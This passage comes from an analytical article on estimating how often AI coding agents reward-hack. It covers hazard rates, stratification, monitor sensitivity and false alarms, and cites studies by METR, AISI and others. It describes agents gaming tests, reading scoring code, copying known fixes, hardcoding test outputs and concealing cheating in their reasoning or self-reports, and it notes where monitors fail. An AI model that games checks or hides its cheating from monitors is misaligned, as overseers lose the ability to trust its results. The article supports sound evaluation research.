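Opus 4.8 scored nine points lower in the strict harness than in the standard one on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of repairs in several programming languages. On SWE-bench Pro it lost 14 points, falling from 87.1% to 73.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on either. The strict harness also reversed some rankings. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.4 both scored about 79% in the standard harness, but in the strict one Composer 2.5 scored 71.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.2%.

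On Pro, Opus 4.8 apparently needed the known fix in only about a quarter of the cases where it used one, and could have written its own in the rest. The auditor judged that 63% of its successes used a known fix, which is 55% of all runs if the audited runs had the published pass rate of 87.1%. The strict harness lowered the model's pass rate by only 14 points, about a quarter of that 55%. This rough estimate assumes that the strict harness blocked all retrieval and nothing else useful. If it also blocked legitimate help, such as online documentation, the model needed the known fixes even less often.

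A task takes a person the same amount of time in both harnesses. Opus 4.8's hourly rate of retrieval would therefore be high in the standard harness and close to zero in the strict one, provided the blocks worked, even if the model was just as ready to look up answers in both. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later fixes from the version history in their own files, but Cursor used copies made before that change. Two evaluators can therefore use the same benchmark name for tasks that are not equally easy to cheat on. Jain reports that even within one harness, agents tried to hack more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

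### Why impossible tasks need their own scale

Whether a task can be solved honestly causes the largest differences in rates. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their five models on ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the task description, and on EvilGenie, where honest solutions exist. The models hacked 78% to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks and at most 2% of the EvilGenie tasks.

Dividing by time makes the disagreement worse. Claude Mythos Preview cheated in 37.5% of its attempts at impossible coding tasks. If each attempt lasted half an hour, the formula would give a hazard of 0.94 per hour and predict cheating in 61% of one-hour runs and 99.9% of eight-hour runs on ordinary work. Nothing in the model's record suggests rates that high. According to *Reward Hacking*, the notes on its system card, Anthropic flagged the model for getting around access restrictions in about 0.2% of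 its training episodes. That figure covers only one kind of misbehaviour, but it comes from a far more varied set of tasks.

Run length also measures something different when a task is impossible. On an ordinary task, a run usually ends when the agent solves the problem, so its length reflects how much work the task took. On an impossible task, a run can end only when the agent cheats, gives up or reaches a limit. If two agents each cheat in 40% of their attempts, but one cheats or gives up after ten minutes and the other after two hours of honest effort, the first agent's hourly rate of cheating is 12 times as high.

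The rate also depends on whether the agent is allowed to give up on a task. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told agents in the article-summary setting that they could skip any task they couldn't solve, cheating dropped to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. A similar option in the programming settings was less effective at reducing cheating.

No fixed factor could convert one kind of rate into the other, because models rank differently on them. Among the four models that Roth and colleagues compared, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the command-line tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench. The practical solution is to put impossible tasks in a separate category, report their rate per attempt, and weight them by how often they occur in the work at hand.

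### Comparing like with like

The same solution works for the other confounders. Epidemiologists face this problem when they compare death rates in two countries, one of which has an older population. They calculate the rate within each age group and then average the groups using one common age structure. For coding agents, the groups, or *strata*, are sets of tasks that are similar in length, difficulty, solvability and ease of cheating. The evaluator estimates each agent's hazard within each stratum and combines the results as

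λ* = Σ wₛ · λₛ

where λₛ is the hazard in stratum s, and wₛ is that stratum's share of the hours in the common mix. The weights must be the same for every agent. To standardize a per-run rate instead, the evaluator averages the per-run rates, weighting each stratum by its share of the runs.

In an invented example, two agents, E and F, each make 1,000 runs on tasks that take a person two hours. E works mostly on tasks where the scoring code is hidden, and F mostly on tasks where it is visible.

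| Tasks | E's runs | E's cheating runs | E's hazard per hour | F's runs | F's cheating runs | F's hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring code hidden | 900 | 18 (2%) | 0.010 | 200 | 2 (1%) | 0.005 |
| Scoring code visible | 100 | 40 (40%) | 0.255 | 800 | 240 (30%) | 0.178 |
| All tasks | 1,000 | 58 (5.8%) | 0.030 | 1,000 | 242 (24.2%) | 0.139 |

F's pooled rate is four times E's, yet E cheats more on both kinds of task. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for length doesn't remove it, because every task has the same length. If the common mix is split evenly between the two kinds of task, the standardized rates are 21% for E and 15.5% for F. The corresponding hazards are 0.133 and 0.092 per hour.

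E has the higher standardized rate under any mix because it is worse in both strata. Real agents are often worse than another agent in one stratum and better in the other, and then the ranking depends on the mix. In the main ranking of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Gemini 3.1 Pro has an average hack rate of 20.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 9.5%. This average weights four kinds of hack equally. Two of them, reading an opponent's prompt and tampering with it, exist only in two-player games, where Gemini cheated in about a third of its runs and Sonnet never did. In single-player games, where the hacks involve a hidden answer file and a bug in the game's code, Sonnet averages 18.9% and Gemini 7.6%.

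Sonnet therefore has the higher standardized rate whenever single-player hacks make up more than about 74% of the mix. A developer whose agent works alone on code might well prefer that weighting to the published one. But each model made only 25 runs with the bugs, in which Sonnet cheated nine times and Gemini twice.

An evaluator has to define the strata by properties of the task, not by what the agent did. A hack can shorten a run or turn a failure into a pass, so grouping runs by how long the agent worked or whether it failed would sort them partly by whether the agent cheated. The evaluator also has to decide how to account for difficulty. A task that is hard for a weak agent may be easy for a strong one, so two agents in the same stratum can still have different reasons to cheat. This matters for comparing how willing the agents are to cheat when stuck, but not for predicting how each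 will behave on those tasks.

Finer strata make the comparison fairer but leave less data in each. Splitting 89 tasks by four properties with two levels each gives 16 strata of five or six tasks, and many of them would contain no hacks. It is usually better to start with the properties that have the largest effects, which on the evidence so far are solvability and ease of cheating. Runs with different prompts or harnesses also have to be kept separate, or at least matched. Roth and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each in its developer's harness, so their table compares combinations of model and harness.

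Outsiders can rarely standardize published rates, because most evaluators release only the pooled rate. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that a report of reward hacking state the unit of analysis, whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, the rule for judging a hack, and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed. If reports also gave the number of runs and hacks for each task, outsiders could standardize the rates.

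### When two suites have nothing in common

Standardization works only if both agents have runs in every stratum that is given weight. If E had worked only on tasks with hidden scoring code and F only on tasks with visible code, the evaluator would have a rate of 2% for E and 30% for F. E could still be the worse agent, as in the table, or F could be far worse. No choice of weights can determine which is true, because half of the necessary rates are missing.

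The experiments above give little support for filling the gaps with uniform adjustments, such as assuming that visible scoring code multiplies every agent's hazard by the same factor. The same vague warning roughly halved the rate for four models but did not reduce it for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and similar training had very different effects in coding and non-coding settings.

METR could remove most of the difference in task length between HCAST and RE-Bench by comparing o3's reward-hacking rate on the seven HCAST tasks of eight hours or more with its rate on RE-Bench. If the agent could read the scoring function only on RE-Bench, the two groups would still have no runs in which cheating was equally easy. Someone would have to create such runs, for instance by hiding the function in half of the RE-Bench runs.

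Roth and colleagues have built a script that could do this on a larger scale. It adds the planted folder to any task written in a common format, so an evaluator could offer the same opportunity to cheat in short and long tasks, or in two unrelated suites, and compare the rates directly. The comparison would cover only hacks that use the folder, so an agent that ignored it and tampered with the scoring in some other way would be counted as not hacking.

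## Hacks that go undetected and false alarms

The hazard formulas assume perfect detection, which real detection methods don't achieve. *Sensitivity* is the share of real hacks that a method flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of clean runs or steps that it flags. Both differ widely between methods and can change with the length of the run.

### High scores, hidden tests and edited files

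The easiest way to detect hacks is to look for implausibly high scores, as METR did for o3 on RE-Bench. But this method finds only hacks that worked, and only on tasks where a score can be implausibly high. Many HCAST tasks are pass or fail, so a successful hack gets the same score as an honest solution.

Tests of the submitted code can also miss hacks. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a hack detector for GSO, a benchmark in which agents make software run faster. The detector uses the majority verdict from several independent GPT-5 reviews. On average, it flagged 30% of a model's solutions as hacks. Hacks that the benchmark's correctness tests didn't catch made up 18% of attempts. If both percentages have the same denominator, the tests missed 60% of the hacks.

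*EvilGenie* compared three ways of detecting reward hacking on the same programming problems: hidden tests, a check for edited test files and a language-model judge. Coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each attempted 154 problems, with ten minutes per problem. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and reviewed by hand the cases that any method flagged. The counts below are sums of the benchmark's published results. They cover all three agents for the hidden tests and the file check, but only OpenAI's and Anthropic's for the judge.

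| Method | Runs | Known hacks | Hacks flagged | Other runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 462 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Check for edited test files | 462 | 14 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 308 | 11 | 9 | 3 |

The hidden tests flagged a run if its code passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. They missed four hacks that also passed the hidden tests and three that failed visible tests. Seven of the runs they flagged were not reward hacks. Three of these contained shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, which *EvilGenie* counts as misbehaviour but not as reward hacking. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or overlooked an unusual input.

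The check for edited files caught the only hack that involved tampering with the tests. Its five other flags came from runs in which Google's agent solved the problem, passed the tests and then deleted the test files, apparently to tidy up.

The GPT-5 judge read only the problem and the final code, not the tests. It missed two hacks, both on problems with an incorrect test, because it treated code written to pass that test as an honest mistake. *EvilGenie* reports the judge's miss rate as 16.7%, or two hacks in 12, although the published counts add up to 11. The miss rate also depends on which model is the judge, since the much older GPT-3.5 missed six.

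The true sensitivities are probably lower, because the researchers spot-checked only some of the runs that none of the three methods had flagged and assumed the rest were clean. Any hacked runs among those left unchecked would count as honest.

Two detection methods can also produce very different rates for the same model. On one set of Anthropic's coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4's hacking rate was 5% according to hidden tests and 14% according to a classifier, though *EvilGenie* notes that the denominator is unclear.

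### Monitors that read the run

A *monitor* is a language model that checks the transcript of a run for cheating. It can catch failed hacks as well as successful ones, but its results depend heavily on its instructions. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested this with a small agent that had to match orders to delivery records. The agent could raise its score by dropping orders from the list or marking unfinished ones complete. Kezendirane replayed all 58 runs to establish what the agent had done and found attempted hacks in 14 of them (24%).

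With one prompt, a small monitor caught four of the 14 hacks and raised no false alarms. With another, it caught 13 but also flagged 24 clean runs, 20 of which had failed the task. An evaluator who reported the share of flagged runs as the cheating rate would get 7% with the first prompt and 64% with the second.

A more capable monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did better with the first prompt, catching nine hacks with one false alarm. But it flagged none of 30 scripted examples of a hack that its prompt didn't mention, in which the agent completed extra orders to raise the completed fraction. It usually described the agent's actions correctly in these examples. A monitor that catches most known hacks may therefore miss almost every instance of a new one.

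False-positive rates vary just as much. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the same detection prompt and threshold on about 5,000 examples. The false-positive rate was 2.2% for the best model and 35.3% for the worst. The worst model would report cheating in about a third of similar transcripts from an agent that never cheats.

Having several monitors vote doesn't remove errors they share. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), every monitor flagged the same 3.5% of clean runs. Monitors also tended to miss hacks when the user in the transcript had accepted the agent's work, because they treated the user's approval as evidence that nothing was wrong.

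In some environments, the transcript alone isn't enough to identify hacks. *BenchShield* asked a model to identify them from the task description, the transcript and the recorded outcome. The model missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the clean runs, which is worse than random guessing. A transcript shows what the agent tried, but the monitor may need the scoring code to tell whether the attempted hack could have worked. *EvilGenie*'s contest problems are short and self-contained, which probably helps explain why its judges did so much better.

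### The UK AI Security Institute's study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a monitor on its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters without leaving the task's scope or breaking its rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, the monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions, and labels both whole runs and individual actions. The action labels could show when in a run each model first cheated, which an evaluator needs to know to estimate a hazard per step, but the rates AISI published are shares of runs.

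AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It also estimated what share of hacks the monitor misses by testing it on examples of cheating that people had identified. If those examples are easier to spot than typical hacks, the monitor misses a larger share than AISI estimated.

AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. That is correct only if missed hacks outnumber false alarms. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of runs and the monitor catches 80% of them. The missed hacks are then 1% of all runs, so wrongly flagging just over 1% of clean runs would make the published rate too high.

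AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models didn't consistently acknowledge their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Relying on self-reports would therefore miss many hacks, and would miss more in models that don't judge their behavior to be wrong.

The models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning either. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for each action how much to reason, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that AISI classified as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

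### Reading the agent's reasoning

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in March 2025 that a monitor could catch far more reward hacking by reading a model's reasoning than by reading only its actions and outputs (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*).

*Terminal Wrench* (2026) measured how much detecting hacks on command-line tasks depends on seeing the agent's reasoning. The researchers had GPT-5.4 judge three versions of each hacking run and set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate runs. It caught 82% of hacks when it saw the full reasoning, 62% when the reasoning had been rewritten to remove any mention of hacking, and 44% when it saw only the actions and their results. Two evaluators could therefore find very different numbers of hacks in the same runs if only one of them has access to the reasoning.

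How a developer trains the model can also reduce sensitivity. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. According to Google's full safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent over the course of training, but features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

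Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. Hacks that the model mentioned would then fall from 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks would rise from 11 to 46. An evaluator who could detect only the mentioned hacks would report a 10% drop in cheating.

This small run was not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop. A new model could therefore have a lower rate than its predecessor partly because it reasons less openly.

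### Correcting the share of flagged runs

If an evaluator knows a monitor's sensitivity and false-positive rate, they can estimate the true per-run rate from the share of runs that the monitor flags. Let p be the true rate, q the flagged share, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Flags come from cheating runs that the monitor catches and clean runs that it flags wrongly:

q = p · s + (1 − p) · f

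Solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It works well when hacks are common but becomes unstable when they are rare.

According to *EvilGenie*, METR's evaluation of GPT-5 found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%), and METR's monitor had a sensitivity of 83.3% and a false-positive rate of 4.6%. At those rates, the monitor would flag about 15 of the 18 cheating runs and 35 of the 771 clean ones, so about 70% of its flags would be wrong.

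Someone who knew only that the monitor had flagged 50 of 789 runs (6.3%) could use the formula to estimate a true rate of 2.2%. The table shows how this estimate changes if the assumed error rates are slightly wrong, and compares it with a case where the monitor flags half of all runs.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-positive rate | Estimate if 6.3% of runs are flagged | Estimate if 50% of runs are flagged |
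|---|---|---|---|
| 83.3% | 4.6% | 2.2% | 58% |
| 83.3% | 3% | 4.2% | 59% |
| 83.3% | 6% | 0.4% | 57% |
| 83.3% | 7% | −0.9% | 56% |
| 70% | 4.6% | 2.7% | 69% |
| 95% | 4.6% | 1.9% | 50% |

When hacks are rare, the estimate depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Raising that rate from 3% to 6% cuts the estimate by a factor of nine, and at 7% the estimate is negative, which is impossible for a true rate. If METR measured the 4.6% false-positive rate on 771 clean runs, chance alone could put it off by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction. When hacks are common, the false-positive rate hardly matters, and most of the uncertainty comes from the sensitivity.

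Even if both error rates were known exactly, 50 flags in 789 runs would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 4.7% for the true hacking rate. If the runs were equally long, the upper end of the interval for the hazard would be about 15 times the lower end.

The correction also requires the monitor to flag hacks more often than clean runs. In *BenchShield*'s transcript-only test, the monitor flagged 35% of hacks (s) and 62.5% of clean runs (f), so the formula would give a lower estimate of cheating when more runs were flagged.

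### What manual review adds

Reviewing the flagged runs by hand removes most of this instability. If reviewers read all 50 flagged runs and correctly dismiss the 35 false alarms, f becomes zero and the formula reduces to the confirmed share divided by s, which is 15/789 divided by 0.833, or 2.3%. If the sensitivity estimate comes from catching 15 of 18 hacks, its 95% interval is 59% to 96%, and the estimated cheating rate ranges only from 2.0% to 3.2%. In its o3 evaluation, METR used its two automatic methods only to select runs for manual review because both raised so many false alarms.

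Reviewers make mistakes too, especially when the model doesn't describe its strategy. METR warned that evaluators might lose confidence in manual review as models improve.

An evaluator who reviews only flagged runs can't find the hacks that the monitor missed. To estimate how many it missed, the evaluator has to read a random sample of the unflagged runs, and a small sample can easily miss rare hacks. If three hacks remain among 739 unflagged runs, a random sample of 100 runs would include none of the three about 65% of the time.

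METR faced the problem of undetected hacks when it tested a monitor on o3's private reasoning. OpenAI ran the monitor on 2,752 of METR's past queries, then gave METR the 15 most suspicious results and ten random ones from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged reasoning discussed reward hacking. But even if all ten random results were clean, up to 26% of the remaining queries could still contain hacking, at 95% confidence.

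### Estimating missed hacks from two methods

When two methods search the same runs, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many hacks both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then seeing what share of a second catch is marked.

METR compared its high-score check with its monitor on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found two of the same hacks. The monitor found two more, and the score check found one that the monitor had missed. If the methods work independently, the estimated total is

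N = (found by the monitor) · (found by the score check)/(found by both) = 4 · 3/2 = 6

The monitor found two of the three hacks that the score check found, which suggests a sensitivity of two thirds. The monitor found four hacks in all, so if that was two thirds of the total, there were six. The two methods together found five, so about one hack went undetected.

This sample is far too small to support a firm conclusion. The monitor caught two of the three hacks that the score check found, so the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 9% to 99%. If the score check had missed one of those two, the estimated total would be eight. If the monitor had also caught the third, the estimate would be five, with none missed by both.

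The methods are unlikely to be independent, either. Both can easily detect a blatant hack that produces an absurdly high score, and both may miss a subtle or failed attempt. If METR's runs had contained another ten hacks that neither method could detect, the true total would be 16, but the formula would still give six. Such estimates are therefore usually too low when some hacks are much easier to find than others.

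METR concluded that it might have substantially undercounted reward hacking. Its search on HCAST could have missed three quarters of o3's cheating runs, which would be enough to explain the gap with RE-Bench that remains after adjusting for length. The cross-check can't rule this out, because a monitor that catches only a quarter of hacks would still catch at least two out of three about 16% of the time.

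METR described the monitor as crude and had spent little time improving its prompt. METR has since improved its monitors, so the estimate of six hacks and the sensitivity of two thirds don't apply to its current evaluations.

### How run length affects detection

Suppose a monitor checks every step separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean steps. If the errors are independent, the share of clean runs with at least one false alarm is

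1 − 0.999ⁿ

where n is the number of steps. That is 2% of clean 20-step runs, 39% of clean 500-step runs and 86% of clean 2,000-step runs. An evaluator who converts any of these shares to a hazard will get 0.1% per step. An agent that never cheats would therefore appear to cheat at a constant hazard.

To keep false alarms to 1% of clean 500-step runs, the monitor must wrongly flag no more than about one clean step in 50,000. It would take about 150,000 clean steps without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the monitor meets this standard.

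False alarms may also cluster, for example when a monitor repeatedly flags the same harmless command. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per step, 100 clean runs of 500 steps contain 50 false alarms on average. If these come in groups of ten within a run, the monitor flags only about 5% of the runs, compared with 39% if they occur independently. An evaluator therefore needs to measure the false-positive rate for whole runs at each length, since the rate per step isn't enough to predict it.

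A monitor that gives one verdict per run can create the opposite pattern. If it wrongly flags 2% of clean runs regardless of their length, an honest agent will appear to have a hazard of 0.12 per hour on ten-minute tasks and only 0.0025 per hour on eight-hour tasks. The hazard appears to fall only because the same false-positive rate is divided by a longer time.

Sensitivity can change with length too. In *RH-Detect*, the four strongest monitors with results on every source caught a smaller share of hacks in the two collections of multi-turn runs with tools than in the others, by 24.7 to 28.4 percentage points. Quan and colleagues caution that the collections also differ in their tasks, types of hack and labelling methods, so length may not be the cause. They excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, a limit that a run reaches after only 64 steps if each step adds 500 tokens.

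Two experiments varied length more directly, though neither used reward hacks in ordinary coding runs. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on artificial agent transcripts of two to 64 turns. Two monitors that were nearly perfect on short transcripts were barely better than chance on long ones, while the other five stayed about as accurate or improved. Accuracy on short transcripts did not predict which monitors would fail on long ones. In *Classifier context rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) found that leading models missed dangerous actions two to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

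A fall in sensitivity can hide a rise in the hazard. Suppose an agent's true hazard is 0.02 per hour on one-hour tasks and 0.04 on eight-hour tasks, and the monitor catches 90% of cheating runs on the short tasks but only 50% on the long ones. With no false alarms, the evaluator would see:

| Task length | True hazard per hour | Runs with a hack | Runs flagged | Apparent hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
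| 1 hour | 0.020 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.018 |
| 8 hours | 0.040 | 27.4% | 13.7% | 0.018 |

The true hazard doubles, but the apparent hazard stays the same.

Longer runs can also make detection easier if they contain several hacks. A monitor with an independent 50% chance of catching each hack will flag 87.5% of runs with three hacks. Having several hacks in a run helps less when the agent repeats one trick that the monitor doesn't recognize, because the monitor may miss it every time.

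Evaluators could measure these effects by inserting known hacks into clean transcripts of different lengths and recording how many the monitor finds. They would also need to vary the type of hack and its position in the run. If the monitor has to identify the exact step, they can calculate its error rates per step as well as per run. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) already tests monitors this way, using long research runs in which the monitor must list the commands that make up the hack. If evaluators knew the monitor's sensitivity at each length, they could divide the 13.7% in the table by the sensitivity for that length, 0.5, before converting it to a hazard, and recover the true value of 0.04 per hour.

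## Whether cheating rises with length as a constant hazard predicts

If an agent cheats in 2% of one-hour runs and its hazard is constant, it should cheat in about 15% of eight-hour runs. An evaluator can check this by measuring the agent's cheating rate at several task lengths. If the rate on eight-hour tasks were 2% or 40%, the hazard formulas would be unreliable for any length the evaluator hadn't tested.

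### Three pictures of when agents cheat

An agent may decide whether to cheat as soon as it reads the task. For example, it might notice that it can read the scoring code, and plan a hack before doing any work. The per-run cheating rate then doesn't depend on task length.

If the hazard is constant, as Ord once assumed for failures, an agent that has not yet cheated is equally likely to start in any hour of work. Longer runs then contain more cheating only because they have more hours.

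An agent may start honestly and then cheat when its attempts keep failing. In that case the hazard rises during the run, so cheating increases with task length faster than a constant hazard predicts.

The table shows how these predictions differ for an agent that cheats in 2% of one-hour runs. The last column assumes the hazard grows with the square root of time, so it is twice as high after four hours of work as after one.

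| Task length | One decision per run | Constant hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 1 hour | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 hours | 2% | 7.8% | 14.9% |
| 16 hours | 2% | 27.6% | 72.6% |

### A regression that tells them apart

One equation covers all three pictures:

ln(−ln(1 − p)) = a + b · ln T

p is the per-run rate on tasks of length T. The equation is a rearranged Weibull curve, with cheating as the event. The evaluator calculates the left side for each task length and plots it against ln T. The line's slope is b, and a sets its height. If b = 0, the agent makes one decision per run. If b = 1, the hazard is constant, and if b is above 1, it rises.

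Suppose an agent cheats in four of 200 one-hour runs and 30 of 200 eight-hour runs. The left side is −3.90 for the short tasks and −1.82 for the long ones. Dividing the difference by ln 8 gives b = 1.0, the value a constant hazard predicts. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 1.5, mostly because there are only four hacks on the short tasks, so even 400 runs would not rule out a hazard that rises or falls moderately.

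If the agent never cheats at some length, the left side is minus infinity and the evaluator can't plot it. A binomial regression with a complementary log-log link, a standard option in statistical software, estimates the same b from the individual runs and can include lengths at which the agent never cheated.

A slope between 0 and 1 could mean that the hazard falls during a run, or that an agent decides to cheat at the start of some runs and has a constant hazard in the others. If it decides to cheat at the start of 5% of runs and has a hazard of 0.01 per hour in the rest, b is 0.37 between one and eight hours and 0.80 between eight and 64 hours. The slope rises because early decisions account for most of the cheating on short tasks, while the hourly hazard accounts for most of it on long ones. An evaluator needs to test at least three lengths to detect this change.

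### What difficulty does to the slope

If longer tasks are also harder, b can be too high. Suppose an agent decides at the start of each task whether to cheat, and cheats on 2% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If 5% of the one-hour tasks and 95% of the eight-hour tasks are hard, its per-run cheating rates are 2.9% and 19.1%. The regression gives b = 0.95, which looks like a constant hazard, although length itself has no effect on whether this agent cheats.

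Differences between tasks of the same length have the opposite effect. Suppose half the tasks at every length can't be hacked, and the agent has a constant hazard of 0.5 per hour on the rest. It cheats in 20% of one-hour runs and 49% of eight-hour runs, so b is only 0.54. By eight hours, the agent has cheated in nearly all the runs where it could, so the rate can't rise much further.

If Zhao's result for failure curves also holds for cheating, a slope of 0.7 is consistent with a constant or even a rising hazard within each task. A slope clearly above 1 is evidence of a rising hazard, but only if the spread of difficulty is the same at every length.

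Repeated runs can correct for the differences between tasks. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of a task both stay clean equals the chance that one run stays clean on a task 2^(1/b) times as long, where b is now the slope within a single task. For a constant hazard the factor is 2, so two four-hour runs are as likely to both stay clean as one eight-hour run. If b is 2, the factor is 1.41. An evaluator can estimate this factor and solve for b. Runs launched together may have the same outcome for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a shared software fault, which would make the hazard appear to rise. Pairing runs launched at different times is safer.

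### SpecBench's growing gap

The best-known evidence that cheating increases with length comes from *SpecBench*, published in May 2026. It has 30 programming projects, with reference solutions ranging from 1,500 lines for a parser to 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. The agent receives a specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests combine those features. For a database, a visible test might check sorting or grouping, and a hidden test might need both in a single query.

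Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever the size of the project, but did much worse on the hidden ones. The benchmark's summary reports that this held-out gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives almost the same figure, 27 points, for the 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed. The 28-point figure may therefore describe the worst runs better than typical ones. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

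The gap can't go into the regression because it isn't an event rate. A 20-point gap could mean that one run in five memorized the tests and the rest were perfect, or that no run cheated but every program failed a fifth of the hidden tests. The per-run cheating rate would be 20% in the first case and zero in the second.

*SpecBench* contains examples of both cheating and honest failure. In one run on the C compiler task, the agent built a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test program to its precomputed output. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

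Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote each feature separately and they didn't work together. The benchmark counts this as reward hacking, but describes one such database as a natural result of working on one test at a time, not deliberate cheating. Under a stricter definition of reward hacking, it is an unintentional bug. Limited time could also have caused some of these failures, since the search usually finished in two to four hours and the largest projects needed far more code.

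Even a compiler that nobody had optimized for SpecBench passed more of the benchmark's visible tests (97.8%) than its hidden ones (83.3%), mainly because the compiler accepted invalid programs. Claude Opus 4.6 had written it under continuous human supervision, using a different set of tests.

If an analyst treated the gap as a per-run rate anyway, the slope would have no clear meaning. For example, if the gap rose steadily from 10% to 38% to 66% over two tenfold increases in code size, the regression would give b = 0.66 for the first increase and 0.35 for the second.

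The researchers sorted a selection of the finished programs into genuine solutions, programs with isolated features, programs that missed unusual cases, and deliberate exploits. The share of runs with deliberate exploits at each project size would be a proper event rate, and one could estimate b from it.

### Chains of two to seven stages

*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, also from May 2026, does count events. Software logged what each agent did, and fixed rules identified exploits such as reading the grader's files or inventing a result to skip a stage. The 13 models it tested, all old now, used an exploit in an average of 8.1% of five-stage chains.

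If this came from a constant hazard per stage, the hazard would be

h = 1 − (1 − 0.081)^(1/5) = 1.7%

The formula 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ then predicts exploits in 3.3% of two-stage chains, 6.5% of four-stage chains, 9.6% of six-stage chains and 11.2% of seven-stage chains, a smooth rise that continues past five stages. In the benchmark, the rate jumped at five stages and then levelled off or dipped slightly, so the constant-hazard curve has the wrong shape.

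The rate may have levelled off by chance. Each model attempted five chains of each length, or 65 per length across the 13 models. A rate of 8.1% is about five chains, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 17%. The 11.2% predicted at seven stages falls within that interval and would be only two more chains. The jump at five stages has better support, because it appeared in all four families of tasks and coincided with the first hidden check. But the sixth stage also has a hidden check, so if such checks raise the hazard, the rate should have kept climbing.

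The benchmark also has a standard and a hard version of each task, with the same ways to cheat in both. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard version and 23 on the hard one. Using these medians as T gives a value of b for each model:

| Model | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% | Not defined |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 2.9 |
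| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 1.2 |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 1.0 |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 0.8 |

For the seven models that cheated on at least 3.9% of standard tasks, b is between 0.8 and 1.2, close to a constant hazard per tool call. For the four with low but nonzero rates, b is between 2.3 and 2.9, but these higher values are very uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for DeepSeek-V3's standard rate is 0.1% to 2.6%, and at 2.6% its b would be only 0.6.

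The values near 1 don't establish a constant hazard either, because the hard versions were more difficult as well as longer. They had more data, added decoys, and tighter limits on time and memory. The increase is evidence against a constant hazard per chance to cheat, at least if the number of chances and the ways to cheat both stayed the same.

Changing the environment had a larger effect than doubling the work. In a hardened version, the grader ran outside the agent's environment, file names varied between runs, each stage had to pass a verification check, and the agent could not access unnecessary files. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). With a constant hazard, tasks would have to be about one-eighth as long to get the same reduction. The regression will therefore underestimate b if a test suite protects its long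 tasks better than its short ones.

### From ten steps to a hundred

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 paper by the SpecBench team, tracked agents as they kept working on the same tasks. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each had 100 steps to improve a program, with a public score guiding the search. The tasks came from the benchmarks KernelBench (43 programs for graphics chips) and ALE-Bench (ten algorithm problems).

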